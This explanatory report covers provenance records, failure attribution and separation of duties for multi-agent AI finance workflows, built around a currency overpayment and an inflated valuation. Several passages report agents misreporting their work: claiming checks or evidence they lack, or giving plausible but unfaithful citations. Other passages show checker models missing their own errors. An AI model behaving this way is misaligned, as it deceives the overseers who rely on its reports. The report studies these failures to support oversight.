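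- An agent is anything that bears some responsibility for an activity, including a person, an organisation or a piece of software.

In a PROV graph, "agent" has a broader meaning than "AI agent". The valuation agent, its accountable owner and the company would all be agents.

A provenance record links each item to the earlier ones it came from. In an example from W3C's *PROV Model Primer* (2013), a blogger called Betty notices what looks like an error in a newspaper's chart of crime statistics. The record leads from the chart to a table that groups the data by region, and from the table to a government dataset. It also shows that Derek made both the table and the chart on behalf of a company, Chart Generators Inc. Betty can then check whether any error was already in the government's data or appeared when Derek grouped it.

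Under the standard, a party that delegates work keeps some responsibility for the outcome, so a delegation link can connect an AI agent to the department that runs it. The standard doesn't say how much responsibility each has, and it uses "responsibility" loosely enough to cover a grammar checker.

PROV is older than today's AI agents and has no special categories for prompts or model responses. *PROV-AGENT* (Souza, Gueroudji and colleagues, 2025) extends it to include them. Each call to a model is recorded as an activity, and the prompt and response as entities, along with the model's name and settings. In the memo example, the agent might have been prompted for annual revenue when it had only December's figure, which would help to explain why it multiplied that figure by twelve.

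Souza and colleagues designed the extension for AI workflows in general. Their example was a workflow, still under development, for a metal 3D printer at Oak Ridge National Laboratory, in which an AI agent makes a decision about each layer. Each decision influences the next, so one mistake could affect thousands of layers. The researchers wrote queries that trace a faulty decision back to the sensor data and forward to the later results it affected. Their preliminary evaluation, which used a workflow that imitates the printer's, shows that such queries are possible, but not how often they would lead an investigator to the right cause.

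### From $120m back to December

An investigator who follows the links backwards from the memo would go through three figures.

| Figure | Who or what produced it | What it came from |
|---|---|---|
| Value of $120m | Valuation agent | Revenue of $24m, multiplied by five |
| Revenue of $24m | Business-development agent | December revenue of $2m, multiplied by twelve |
| December revenue of $2m | The target's finance team | The target's monthly accounts |

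The $120m is therefore December's revenue multiplied by 60. An executive who saw it in that form would probably have asked whether December was a typical month.

The business-development agent should have labelled the $24m "annualised from December" when it passed the figure on, because the valuation agent needed that information before choosing a multiple. An investigator can work without the label but needs the link between the first and second rows. If the valuation agent's record contains only "$24m", the investigator has to search the other department's files for that number. The search might also find a sales forecast or a loan of $24m, and the investigator would have to guess which figure the agent used.

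Following the links forward from the $24m would also find any other figures in the memo that depend on it, such as a growth rate or a market share.

### Figures that carry their own labels

Recalculating the memo would not have caught the error, since five times $24m is $120m. Errors that recalculation would miss seem to be common. *FinVerify* (Guan, Chen and colleagues, 2026) used a model to classify 190 wrong answers from financial agents, with no check by hand. The model attributed only two to faulty arithmetic or accounting. It attributed 145 to evidence that was missing, wrong or did not support the answer, and 32 to use of the wrong definition or method.

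Only three of the 190 errors mainly involved the wrong period. But *FinRetrieval* (2026) found that confusion over periods was the most common error pattern when agents looked up financial data, for example when a company's first quarter did not start in January. The mix of errors probably depends on the task.

In *NumTrace*, Zhu, White and colleagues (2026) call one type of error "right number, wrong account". They asked GPT-6 Astra how many shares the investment group Point72 held in the games company Take-Two. It answered 256, which the filing lists as the holding of a single firm in the group. The whole group held 2,854,645.

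The researchers put 540 questions about US company filings to three agents. They checked whether each number's digits and arithmetic matched the source, and separately whether it referred to the right organisation, concept, period, unit and scope (such as one firm or a whole group). Depending on the agent, 5% to 15% of the numbers the researchers could score passed the first check but failed the second, which is the type of error in the memo. These errors made up 68% to 82% of all failures, partly because the researchers counted correct arithmetic on the wrong inputs among them.

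A typed figure carries this information in fixed fields. The table shows what the business-development agent passed on and what it could have passed on instead.

| Field | As passed on | As a typed figure |
|---|---|---|
| Amount and unit | $24m | 24 million US dollars |
| Concept | Revenue | Annualised revenue |
| Period | None | 1–31 December |
| Method | None | December revenue × 12 |
| Source | None | The target's December accounts, revenue line |

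A simple program could then refuse to apply the multiple to any figure based on less than twelve months. The multiple needs a label too, because "five times revenue" doesn't specify which revenue. In the payment example, the unit alone would have stopped the accounts-payable agent from guessing euros.

The fields can also be wrong. If the business-development agent had entered "last twelve months" as the period, the program would have accepted the $24m. It is safer to have software copy the period and unit from the source, if it can read them there.

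Guan and colleagues' checker compares a figure's period, unit, source and formula with the evidence, and gives no verdict if the evidence is insufficient. On questions where it could use the machine-readable figures that US companies file with the SEC, it accepted only one wrong answer in 596 decisions. On longer analyses written by agents, it accepted 21 wrong answers, compared with 120 for an AI judge that had less evidence. But it accepted only 69 correct answers and rejected 65. Many acquisition targets are private companies that file nothing with the SEC, so a checker would have less evidence for their figures.

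### Correct results without provenance

A company may also want to trace correct figures. *Correct Is Not Governed* (Salas, 2026) divides the provenance of a piece of work into three forms. Decision provenance identifies the rules and facts that governed a decision. Execution provenance is the evidence that someone or something completed a task. Change provenance records which earlier work depends on a rule or fact, so the company knows what is out of date when it changes.

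A payment can be correct even when the process behind it is faulty. Suppose the treasury agent pays a supplier the right amount on the right day, but cites a payment policy that expired last year. The current policy happens to allow the payment too. Another agent reported "no duplicate found" without searching, and by chance there was no duplicate. The company then changes its contract with the supplier, but has no record of which queued payments used the old prices. Nobody has lost money yet, but any of these faults could easily make the next payment wrong.

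Salas built a system called MATRIX to record all three forms. In it, models read documents and make judgments, while ordinary software tracks versions, evidence and dependencies. Salas wrote most of the test cases and ran each only a few times, so the results show how the system behaves but not how well it would work in a company.

The test of decision provenance had five scenarios, each run three times. An agent's citations are sound if every record it cites governs the decision, and complete if it cites every record that does. An ordinary workflow, in which the model searched for documents and then acted, chose the expected action in all 15 runs, but in six of them it cited records that did not govern the decision. All six runs came from the same two scenarios. In one of those scenarios, the model cited a research note that had no authority.

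One version of MATRIX made no such errors and another made two, so using the system still requires judgment. MATRIX also used more model calls than the ordinary workflow, which may explain part of the improvement.

The test of execution provenance involved approving a new supplier, which had six requirements. The agent claimed to have dealt with a data-processing agreement but did not have the required evidence. The model had already reviewed its own plan, which was complete. The ordinary workflow accepted the claim and closed the case in all three runs, while MATRIX kept it open. Even after a plan has been reviewed, its execution evidently still needs to be checked.

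### Work that a change makes out of date

In the test of change provenance, a privacy policy changed after the agent had completed all six tasks, and the change affected only one of them. MATRIX used its dependency records to find the affected task and repeated only that one. The comparison workflow had no such records, so it repeated all six to be safe. Over three runs, MATRIX repeated 3 tasks and the comparison workflow repeated 18.

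Both workflows ended up with correct, current results, so the test shows that dependency records can save work, but not that they prevent errors. The sixfold saving comes from the design of a single case, in which one task in six was affected. Salas told both workflows about the new policy, and so did not test whether they would have noticed it themselves.

In *From Agent Loops to Deterministic Graphs*, Rosen and Rosen (2026) describe software that gives each step an identifier based on its instructions, its inputs and the identifiers of the steps before it. A change to one input therefore changes the identifiers of all the steps that depend on it, and no others. They found this benefit in two tests with a memo about expanding telehealth.

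When the researchers updated an unrelated document about staffing, the software with declared dependencies left the memo untouched in all three runs. Without declared dependencies, the model rewrote the memo every time. It added irrelevant staffing material in two of three runs, and in all three when the researchers told it what had changed. In the other test, they changed the criteria for the memo's recommendation. Every system produced a correct final memo, but only the one with declared dependencies kept the intermediate documents consistent with it.

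The acquisition memo could have the same problem. Suppose the company discovers the error and asks an agent to correct the memo using the last twelve months' revenue of $15m. The value in the memo falls to the correct $75m, but the business-development agent's file still contains "revenue $24m". The next agent to open that file could repeat the mistake.

### A rule that blocked every complete case

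MATRIX can also block an agent from making a decision if a required type of document is missing. In Salas's own test cases, this rule stopped all 12 runs with a missing document and none of the 120 runs with complete documents, although those 120 were repeated runs of only 12 cases.

Salas then tried the approach on 30 invented cases that AI models had written and reviewed without seeing the rule. The reviewers judged 23 incomplete and seven complete. The rule blocked all 30, so its 77% accuracy was no better than that of a program that blocks everything. After an attempted repair, the rule let through only three of the 20 complete cases in a larger set of 40.

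The software did what the rule required, but the rule did not fit cases that someone else had written. A finance department could make the same mistake by requiring a purchase order for every invoice. The rule might work well in a test on office equipment and then block the rent and the electricity bill, which often have no purchase order. Staff might get used to overriding the rule, even when it was right to block a payment. A company should test such a rule on complete cases as well as incomplete ones, preferably cases that the rule's designers have not seen.

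### Where the trail misleads

An accurate trail can still lead to a wrong source. Suppose the target had recorded some of January's sales in December to impress buyers. Every link from the $120m to the December accounts would be accurate, but the accounts would still be wrong. Salas acknowledges a similar problem with decisions. If a model accepts the wrong policy as the one that applies, MATRIX preserves the mistake. In either case, the investigator would at least know which document or judgment to question.

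Some links are also less reliable than others. *From Agent Traces to Trust* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes links that software records during the work, links that a person or model infers afterwards, and links that the agent declares, such as citations. It considers the agent's declarations the weakest.

*Correctness is not Faithfulness in RAG Attributions* (2024) distinguishes correct citations from faithful ones in models that search for documents before answering. A citation is correct if the document supports the statement, but faithful only if the model relied on that document. According to *How Do LLMs Cite?* (2026), a model might answer from memory and then add a citation that merely looks plausible.

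*Attributable Post-Rationalization in RAG Citations* (Khan and Bhuyan, 2026) tested how easily a model's citation can be shifted to a different source. In one example, the researchers gave a small model five passages and asked who plays the Joker in the Batman film *The Dark Knight*. The model correctly answered Heath Ledger and cited an article about the actor. The researchers then copied four words of its answer into a passage about a Batman cartoon and asked again. The model gave the same answer but cited the cartoon passage.

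This happened with about one in seven cited sentences on two of the three question sets based on Wikipedia, with 9% on the third, and with 3% on a set based on other web pages. These rates come from an open model with 7 billion parameters, so they may not apply to the much larger models of late 2026. Khan and Bhuyan note that the cartoon passage did contain the words by then, so citing it was somewhat reasonable. But such a citation could still mislead an investigator. If the valuation agent cited a presentation that happened to contain "$24m", the investigator might open it, find the number and stop looking.

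A log of the files an agent opened is better evidence than a citation, but it doesn't prove that those files affected the result. W3C's data model gives the example of an artist who mixes some paint but never puts it on the canvas, so the painting doesn't derive from that paint even though the artist used it. To find out whether a file affected the result, the company would usually have to run the agent again without that file.

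The link between a figure and its source often breaks when people or agents copy text. If an analyst pastes "revenue $24m" into a slide, the slide does not record where the number came from. A PROV graph treats the original and the copy as separate entities, so a person or program has to record the connection. Records can also end where an agent's work passes to ordinary software because, as Souza and colleagues point out, agent frameworks typically store prompts and responses separately from the rest of the workflow. When a link is missing, outdated work can stay in use because the software cannot detect that it depends on something that has changed. Wang and colleagues found no benchmark that tests the whole chain of provenance, so there is little evidence on how often a trace remains complete in practice.

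Two systems can use different rules for what counts as the same document. Suppose a supplier resends an invoice after correcting its address. Procurement's system treats it as the same invoice, but the accounts-payable system gives it a new number because the text has changed. Each record is accurate, but the trail splits in two, and a search for duplicate numbers would miss the second copy. *Operational Identity* (Case, 2026) explains that a system can apply such a rule consistently even though nobody has written it down, so a search for contradictions may not reveal it. Case recommends comparing the stated rule with how the system groups records. One pair that should match but doesn't is enough to expose the problem. The company could test for this by submitting an invoice twice, with a trivial change, and checking whether both copies get the same transaction number.

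## Can the record show which agent caused the error?

With complete records, an investigator can trace the €184,000 back to the Danish invoice. But the trail passes through three agents, and at least two of them could have prevented the error. Failure attribution means using the record of a failed run (one job's passage through the agents) to identify the agent and the step responsible. Researchers have begun to give this task to AI models, mainly because people take a long time to read long logs. When a run contains several mistakes, the answer depends partly on the rule for choosing among them, and two of the main benchmarks use different rules.

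### The earliest decisive error

Zhang, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Which Agent Causes Task Failures and When?*, introduced the task together with a benchmark called Who&When. They define a decisive error as a mistake whose correction would have turned the failed run into a successful one. Let τ be the run and Z(τ) its result, which is 1 for a failure and 0 for a success. If τ[i,t] is the same run with agent i's mistake at step t corrected, the set of decisive errors is

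C(τ) = {(i, t) : Z(τ) = 1 and Z(τ[i,t]) = 0}

The answer is the pair (i, t) in C(τ) with the smallest t, which is the first step whose correction would have made the run succeed.

In the kroner example, the company would have paid the right amount if the procurement agent had passed on "184,000 DKK" or if the accounts-payable agent had looked up the currency instead of guessing. Both mistakes are decisive errors, and the formula selects the procurement agent only because it acted first. Zhang and colleagues needed one answer per run, and the earliest error is a convenient choice, but that doesn't mean leaving out a currency is worse than making one up.

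Who&When contains 184 failed runs from 127 systems that tried to answer general questions, often by searching the web. An algorithm assembled 126 of the systems, each for a single question, and these produced one run each. The other 58 runs came from Magentic-One, a hand-designed system. Three experts spent about 84 hours labelling the runs, or 27 minutes per run, and were unsure about 15% to 30% of their own labels until they discussed them. The best early methods identified the right agent in 53.5% of runs and the right step in 14.2%.

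### The missed check

In *Seeing the Whole Elephant*, Chen, Wang and colleagues (2026) use a different rule for their benchmark, TraceElephant, and look for the earliest step at which failure becomes inevitable. If a later agent has an explicit duty to catch a mistake, the run can still recover, so they place the failure at the missed check. In their example, one agent makes up a fact and a verifier fails to notice it two steps later, so they attribute the failure to the verifier.

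Under this rule, the answer for the payment depends on who was supposed to verify the currency.

| Agent with a duty to compare the currency with the invoice | Earliest decisive error | Missed-check rule |
|---|---|---|
| None | Procurement agent | Probably the procurement agent |
| Accounts-payable agent | Procurement agent | Accounts-payable agent |
| Treasury agent | Procurement agent | Treasury agent |
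| Accounts-payable and treasury agents | Procurement agent | Treasury agent, which had the last chance to catch it |

The last row is a little odd because giving the treasury agent a second check moves the failure from accounts payable to treasury, even though the accounts-payable agent behaved in exactly the same way. The treasury agent also never sees the PDF, so the company would have given it a duty it could not carry out.

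Chen and colleagues' formal definition is stricter than their example because it counts a failure as inevitable only if every possible continuation of the run fails. Read literally, this means the payment could still have gone right until very late, since an agent with access to the invoice might have opened it. Assigned duties make the rule practical by determining which possible corrections count. But those duties may not appear in the log. If the company never decided who should check the currency, an investigator cannot work it out from the agents' messages.

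The earliest-decisive-error rule identifies one of the causes, while the missed-check rule identifies which agent failed at an assigned task. After an expensive mistake, procurement would probably prefer the missed-check rule and treasury the earliest-decisive-error rule. A company should choose its rule before it knows which department will benefit, or report the results of both.

### Accuracy with full and partial records

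TraceElephant contains 220 failed runs from three systems. It includes a description of each system and, for each step, everything the agent received and what it produced. Three experts labelled the agent and step that caused each failure. Before they discussed the difficult cases, their agreement was 0.72 on the agent and 0.64 on the step, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. Even with the full record, the experts often chose different steps, and a tool's accuracy only measures how often it matches the label they eventually settled on.

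The main tests used GPT-4o, a model from 2024, which could look up individual steps as it worked.

| Information available to the model | Right agent | Right step |
|---|---|---|
| Full record and the correct answer to the task | 65.9% | 30.3% |
| Full record without the correct answer | 59.1% | 26.1% |
| Agents' outputs and the correct answer only | 54% | 17% |

Investigators looking into the payment would already know the correct answer, because the invoice shows what the company owed. The acquisition memo would be harder to investigate because the target has no single correct value, though investigators could at least give the model the target's revenue for the last twelve months.

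Leaving out the agents' inputs and the description of the system made identifying the faulty step less reliable, and had a smaller effect on identifying the responsible agent. In the payment example, the outputs alone would not show whether the procurement agent dropped the currency or never received one.

Early errors can also be harder to find, perhaps because they show only when later work fails. In Magentic-One's runs, the model identified the step where the error occurred 8% of the time when that step was in the first third of the run, and 52% of the time when it was in the last third. The other two systems did not show this pattern. The payment's currency disappears at the first handoff, so a similar weakness would make that error hard to trace.

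### Following an error through the log

Liao and colleagues try to separate the original error from its consequences by modelling how it spread. Applied to the payment, their method would work roughly as follows:

1. Find the step where the failure becomes visible, which is the transfer of €184,000.
2. Turn the log into a graph that shows which steps used the output of which earlier steps.
3. Follow the graph back from the transfer, then go forward again and mark where an error entered, spread, changed or disappeared. The procurement agent drops the currency, the accounts-payable agent replaces it with euros, and the treasury agent passes the euros on.
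4. Look separately for loops in which agents keep repeating an unsuccessful attempt. Select up to two candidate errors from the loops and up to two from the spreading errors.
5. Ask a model whether correcting each candidate would have prevented the failure, and choose one.

Liao and colleagues call the last stage "counterfactual verification", but the model only judges what would probably have happened. Nobody runs the agents again.

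On Who&When, without access to the correct answers, the method identified the right agent in 74.1% of the 58 runs from a hand-designed system and the right step in 32.8%. In the 126 runs from systems that an algorithm had assembled, it identified the right agent in 66.7% and the right step in 50.0%. Random guessing gets 12% of agents and 4% of steps right in the first group, and 29% and 19% in the second. Over all 184 runs, the method did far better than guessing, but it still named the wrong agent in 31% of runs and the wrong step in 55%.

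These results also come from GPT-4o. Three newer models with downloadable weights, including DeepSeek-V4-Flash, did worse on all four measures, perhaps because the method suited GPT-4o. In *ASCon*, Jiang, Ran and colleagues (2026) had more success with a model trained specifically for attribution. On a different collection of coding, maths and general agent tasks, the model found the right agent 81.0% of the time and the right step 63.3%. Two general models from 2026 did much worse on the same runs, so a newer general model is evidently not enough by itself. DeepSeek-V4-Pro scored 54.3% and 32.7%, and Gemini-3.1-Flash scored 62.0% and 23.3%.

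A high score can also come from a shortcut. Naagarajan and Streif (2026), in *Structural Baselines Matter for Agent Failure Detection and Attribution*, examined simulated customer-service runs for an airline and a retailer. A rule that ignored the content of each run and always named the last step was right 67% to 96% of the time. In most of these failures, the agent had given up while the goal was still within reach, and by convention the point where it gave up was labeled as the error. Replay could confirm a decisive step in only 66 of 596 failures, and on those the rule did little better than chance.

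A company could fool itself in the same way. If most of the past errors in its test set were in treasury, a tool that always named the treasury agent would look accurate, but it would name the wrong agent for the error in the kroner payment.

### Replaying a run with one step corrected

*Attributing Agent Failures to Their History Needs an Executed Counterfactual* (Pakhomov and Nijkamp, 2026) argues that investigators cannot tell from a finished log whether something caused the failure or merely happened alongside it. They should test the explanation by restoring the situation just before the suspected step, correcting that step and letting the same agents continue. For the payment, an investigator would give the accounts-payable agent "184,000 DKK" and see how much the treasury agent queues.

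*ReplayRCA* (Canale and Soulis, 2026) tested 13 recent models this way on 62 failed runs from a simulated online shop, where agents had to pay refunds, handle product recalls and correct stock records. Each model read a failed run, chose one step and proposed a different action for it. The original agent then continued from that point five times. The researchers also replayed the agent's original action five times at the same step and subtracted its success rate, because an agent may do better on a second attempt without any help.

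The best model, Grok 4.7, raised the success rate by 51.3 percentage points. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra raised it by 42.9 and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 by 36.1, though the Claude models ran below their highest reasoning setting. With only 62 runs, none of the differences between models was statistically significant after correction for multiple comparisons. Five of the runs were not repaired by any model.

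So late-2026 models can often find a correction that works, even in runs averaging 66 steps. But a single agent did all the work in each run, so the models did not have to identify which agent caused the error. No one appears to have published a test of attribution on payments that language-model agents pass between departments.

A correction can also work at a step other than the one where the error began. Canale and Soulis give the example of an agent that skips the refund policy at step 5 and pays the wrong refund at step 40. Either making it read the policy or correcting the refund could save the run. Likewise, a replay of the payment could succeed with a correction at either the procurement agent's step or the accounts-payable agent's. This would confirm that both agents made a decisive error, but it wouldn't establish which of them should have prevented it.

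Chen and colleagues added replay to their own method, but it helped only slightly. Accuracy rose from 30.3% to 33.3% in identifying the step that caused the error, and from 65.9% to 66.7% in identifying the agent. They examined only the next three steps after each correction because many failures came from the system's design, and correcting one step would often not have saved the whole run.

### Random variation and changed data

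A language model can give different answers to the same input. Its temperature setting controls how randomly it chooses words, but even a temperature of zero does not make a hosted model fully repeatable. *Causal Attribution for Agentic Decisions* (2026) cites research by the AI company Thinking Machines Lab that explains why. Servers process requests in batches, and the results of the calculations can vary slightly with how busy the server is.

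Luan, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Repair or Resample?*, measured how often failures recur, using 536 failed runs on web tasks, all at temperature zero. When they reran the whole task, the same failure occurred 67.97% of the time. They then built a system that feeds the agents their recorded inputs and replies up to a chosen step and lets them act freely from there, which raised the figure to 80.78%. With this system, the failure recurred in all three attempts in only 52.43% of cases, compared with 41.42% for complete reruns.

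Suppose the accounts-payable agent guesses euros in four out of five replays and asks about the currency in the fifth. An investigator who changed something irrelevant and ran three replays would have about a 49% chance (1 − 0.8³) of seeing at least one correct payment, and might wrongly conclude that the change had fixed the problem.

Running ten replays with the correction and ten without would be better. If all ten corrected runs produced the right payment and only two of the others did, the correction very probably made the difference. *Causal Agent Replay* (2026) proposes a similar method, which repeats a step many times and measures how the distribution of outcomes shifts. So far, only synthetic cases support the method.

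The restored starting point can also be wrong. Pakhomov and Nijkamp saved the state of a test system at 24 points and restored several copies of each. In a version where tools failed at random 5% of the time, the copies agreed with one another but differed from the original run in nine of the 24 cases. With a 20% failure rate, they differed from it in 20 cases. The saved state left out the system's position in its sequence of random numbers, and adding it removed all the differences.

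These tests used a fixed procedure instead of a language model, and the final result was the same every time. They still show that comparing copies with one another is not enough. An investigator should first replay the run without any correction and compare it with the original record.

A more ordinary problem is that data outside the agents can change before a replay. Suppose that after the overpayment, someone in accounts payable adds "bills in kroner" to the supplier's file. A replay a week later reads the updated file and pays the right amount, so the accounts-payable agent appears to have done nothing wrong. Luan and colleagues' method depends on resetting, isolating or restoring such data. The company would need the supplier file, purchase order and exchange rate as they were on the day of the overpayment, and the same version of the model, which the vendor may have withdrawn. It would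 also need to disconnect the agents from the bank, or a replay could pay the supplier again.

### Causes that are not an agent's step

An attribution tool can only assign an error to a cause on its list of possible causes. *CausalLoss-Fin* (Sharma, 2026) uses simulated card payments to show how this limit can lead to financial losses. In one kind of failure, a customer's payment goes through, but the confirmation message is lost. The agent checks several times, finds no confirmation and closes the case. The customer never receives the goods they paid for, and the merchant loses the value of the order plus a fee.

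Sharma created 545 failures with known causes, 365 of which came from faults in message delivery. A method that could identify only the agent's steps as causes attributed all 365 to the agent. Those 365 failures had caused $114,383 in losses. Sharma points out that the misattribution was inevitable because the method had no way to identify a lost message as the cause. The agents were fixed procedures rather than language models, and the dollar amount depends on the simulation, but the same limitation applies to any tool that can choose only from a list of agents and steps.

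If the invoice amount lost its "kroner" label because the handoff format has no currency field, a tool that reads only the agents' steps would probably identify the procurement agent as the cause. The agent's owner could rewrite its instructions or switch to a better model, but the handoff would still omit the currency from the next Danish invoice.

Some failures also have two causes, each of which is enough on its own. Suppose the procurement agent drops the currency, and the accounts-payable software separately changes every currency to euros. If the company corrects only the procurement agent, the software still changes kroner to euros. If it corrects only the software, the currency is still missing and the agent guesses euros. Neither correction alone saves the payment, so no error counts as decisive, but both faults are still causes under the NESS test.

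When no single correction fully repairs a failure, *DCFA* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) chooses the one that reduces the failure the most. That helps when each correction recovers part of the loss, but here each of the two faults is enough to cause the failure, so correcting only one recovers nothing. Sharma instead looks for the smallest set of corrections that together repair the failure. This method found the planted causes in all 365 delivery failures, including 70 with two independently sufficient faults. Correcting one fault at a time found the causes in none of those 70.

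According to Sharma's summary, *Rethinking Failure Attribution in Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) argues that a failure often has several plausible attributions, and that a single correct answer results from how researchers design benchmarks. This is a good reason for investigators to have a tool list every step that might have mattered.

### What an internal inquiry can use

If the handoff records are complete, a person can find the missing currency without an attribution model, because there are only a few records to read. A model would be more useful for a memo that took agents hundreds of steps to prepare, or for finding patterns in a large number of small errors.

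An AI model's diagnosis of a failure only suggests where to look. Canale and Soulis asked GPT-6 Luna, an OpenAI model, to diagnose each of 62 failures twice, and it chose the same step both times in only 74% of cases. Investigators could ask the model several times, check every suggested step against the original documents, and then replay the run with and without the most plausible corrections.

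Charging departments automatically based on a tool's answers would be a bad idea. With the 69% accuracy that Liao and colleagues' method achieved on Who&When, a company would charge 31 of every 100 wrong payments to the wrong agent's department. These mistakes might not even out, because a tool that tended to name the last agent would keep charging treasury for other departments' errors. The 69% also can't be taken as the probability that the tool is right about a particular payment, since finance runs may be easier or harder than the ones in the benchmark.

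Good records can prove that the currency was present in one agent's input and missing from its output. Repeated replays can give strong evidence that passing it on would have prevented the overpayment. But neither can prove that an agent's owner was negligent. To judge that, investigators need to know which agent was supposed to check the currency, whether it could see the invoice, and what its owner knew about earlier errors.

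## Do separate agents provide separation of duties?

Companies divided financial work among employees to prevent wrong payments long before they used AI agents. One person adds a supplier to the system, another approves its invoices, a third releases the money, and a fourth reconciles the company's books with the bank statement. A clerk who could do all four jobs could invent a supplier, approve its invoices, send the money to a private account and hide the payment in the books. When four people share the work, the clerk needs a colleague's help to do this, and an honest mistake has to get past more than one person.

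*Federal Internal Control Standards*, which the US Government Accountability Office (GAO) sets for federal agencies, tells managers to consider separating authority, custody and accounting. For a payment, one person approves it, another controls the money and a third records it. GAO acknowledges that this cannot completely prevent fraud, because employees can collude. Two AI agents can defeat the control without colluding if they make the same mistake.

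Every step in the kroner payment after the first handoff relies on the same figure, even though the duties look well separated because three departments each run their own agent.

| Duty | Who does it | What they rely on | Does it catch the error? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Creating the supplier | Procurement staff | The supplier's registration documents | No, the supplier is genuine |
| Entering the invoice | Accounts-payable agent | "184,000" from the procurement agent | No, the agent fills in euros |
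| Releasing the money | Treasury agent, after a manager's approval | "€184,000" from the accounts-payable agent | No |
| Reconciling the bank account | An accountant or another agent | The books and the bank statement, which both show €184,000 | No, they match |

The reconciliation would reveal a payment missing from the books, but here the books and the bank show the same wrong amount. A comparison with the supplier's statement would work better, because that statement is in kroner and comes from outside the chain.

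Giving all the work to one agent would be worse than dividing it. An AI that can create suppliers, approve invoices and release payments can combine under a single identity duties that financial controls have separated for decades, according to PYMNTS's *How CFOs Are Building Approval Controls Finance Agents Can't Break* (2026). Splitting that agent into three, each with its own permissions, solves this problem but doesn't guarantee that any of them will notice another's mistake.

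### What makes a checker independent

A checker is useful only if it can be right when the maker is wrong. It needs its own information, its own judgement, the authority to stop the transaction, and no incentive to let it through. A human checker who opens the invoice, understands it, can refuse to sign and gets no bonus for speed meets all four conditions.

The people who configure an agent may have bonuses that give them a reason to weaken its checks, even though the agent itself has none. Suppose a procurement manager has a daily target for invoices processed and also writes the checking agent's instructions. To meet the target, the manager might tell the agent to flag only obvious errors. The agent would then let other errors through, as a clerk hurrying to meet the same target might.

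Hiring a second clerk is expensive, but a company can copy an agent almost for free, so it can easily add a checker that is nearly identical to the agent whose work it checks.

| What the two agents share | What it weakens | How the kroner error could get past both |
|---|---|---|
| Model | Judgement | Both interpret an ambiguous "kr" in the same way |
| Prompt author | Judgement and incentives | The author forgot foreign currencies in both sets of instructions |
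| Data source | Information | Both read a supplier file that wrongly says "bills in euros" |
| Login credentials | Authority | Either agent can both enter and approve a payment |
| Orchestration layer | Information and authority | The software withholds the PDF from both, or skips the check |

There is direct evidence that a check is weaker when the checking agent uses the same model as the agent it checks. In *Verification Mirage* (2026), six models judged wrong answers to questions about medical images. The researchers used a fresh conversation each time and hid which model had written the answer. The odds of a model accepting a wrong answer were still higher when it had produced the answer itself. *Partially Correlated Verifier Cascades in LLM Harnesses* (2026) cites research by Tsui on 14 open models. On average, the models missed 64.5% of their own errors when checking their work, but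 caught the same errors when those came from outside.

A company may gain little by having a model review its own work in a new session, even though the model then doesn't see the conversation that led to the mistake. *When Does a Second Model Help?* (Song, 2026) reports that a model scored 28.6% when it reviewed its work in a new session and 27.1% in the original session, a difference that was not statistically significant. The score combines how many planted errors the model found with how many of its findings were real.

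Shared instructions can have a similar effect. *A Model-Conditional Audit of Decision-Valid Quotienting for Repeated LLM Verifiers* (2026) simulated a majority vote of five checks. With independent errors, the vote raised accuracy from 66.1% to 77.1%. With a common cause of error in the prompt, it raised accuracy only to 71.2%, about half the gain. The researchers chose the strength of the common cause, so the simulation illustrates the problem but doesn't measure how common it is.

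Even two very different models can make the same error if they share a data source. If the company gave "revenue $24m" to valuation agents from two vendors, both would arrive at $120m. To catch an error in the revenue figure, the second agent would have to start from the target's monthly accounts.

Authority depends on who can change the agents as well as on what the agents can do. COSO recommends separating the ability to configure an AI system from the authority to approve its outputs, and requiring several people to approve a change to the threshold for automatic posting. Otherwise, a developer in accounts payable could raise the amount at which the checking agent stops a payment, and so control both how payments are made and how they are checked.

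The operator of the orchestration layer may have even more control, because that software determines what the checker sees and whether the check runs at all. GAO says agencies should prevent individuals from controlling all critical stages of a process or overriding automated ones. A company that applied this to its agents would let someone other than the operator confirm that every check ran.

### How often models make the same mistakes

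COSO also suggests comparing the outputs of "independent" AI models, but models from different companies are less independent than this implies. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) examined answers to multiple-choice questions on two public leaderboards. On the one with 71 models, two models that were both wrong chose the same wrong answer about 60% of the time, compared with a third of the time for random choices. On the other, with 349 models, they did so 42% of the time, compared with 13% for random choices.

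Models from the same company agreed on wrong answers more often. More accurate models also agreed on wrong answers more often, even when their companies and designs differed. In an extreme case, a Google model and one from the company Writer gave the same answer to 99.87% of the questions that both got wrong, although Kim and colleagues knew of no public connection between them.

These percentages describe which wrong answer two models choose when both are wrong, but a company also needs to know how often both are wrong. *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (Kohli, 2026) tested this with nine models from seven families, including Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. In the main test, the models judged whether one statement followed from another, contradicted it or did neither. All nine were wrong on 51 of 1,000 items, whereas independent errors would have produced less than one. When all nine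 gave the same answer, it was wrong about 9% of the time.

Kohli converts the correlation into an effective number of independent models. If k is the number of models and φ is the average correlation between their errors, then

effective number = k / (1 + (k − 1)φ)

For the nine models, the correlation φ was 0.391, which makes them equivalent to 2.18 independent models. By the same formula, two models with this correlation are equivalent to 1.44 independent ones, and adding more models could never raise the figure above about 2.6.

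People share errors too, but errors were less correlated among the people who labelled these items than among the models. The correct answer was the majority view of 100 people, so some of the models' shared "errors" may have been reasonable minority interpretations. The currency of an invoice is usually less open to interpretation.

Mixing models from different families seems to reduce shared errors only a little. In *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026) tested 15 open models on true and false claims, reading each model's verdicts from its internal activity. With one method of reading the verdicts, the correlation between two models' errors was 0.36 within a family and 0.26 across families, but the share of false claims that both models accepted was 9.8% within families and 8.9% across them. With another method, mixed pairs did slightly worse,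 both accepting 8.9% of false claims compared with 8.4% for pairs from the same family.

Individual pairs varied much more, from 0.5% to 29% depending on the models and the dataset. Testing a pair on the company's own invoices is therefore probably more informative than checking that its models have different makers.

Song's results for a different reviewer are more encouraging, though they have a similar complication. Song planted 150 errors in 30 pieces of work (code, tutorials and presentation scripts). One review by the model that wrote the work plus one by GPT-5.4 found 56.7% of the errors, while two reviews by the original model found 42.7%. However, the mixed pair did not do significantly better than two reviews by GPT-5.4, so the improvement may have come from using a better reviewer rather than a different one. A cheaper model from another company was no better at reviewing than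 the original model.

### What correlation does to a second check

Gorbett and colleagues give a formula for the errors that get past two checkers. If the checkers miss a share p₁ and p₂ of the errors, and the correlation between their misses is ρ, then the share that both miss is

p₁p₂ + ρ√(p₁(1 − p₁)p₂(1 − p₂))

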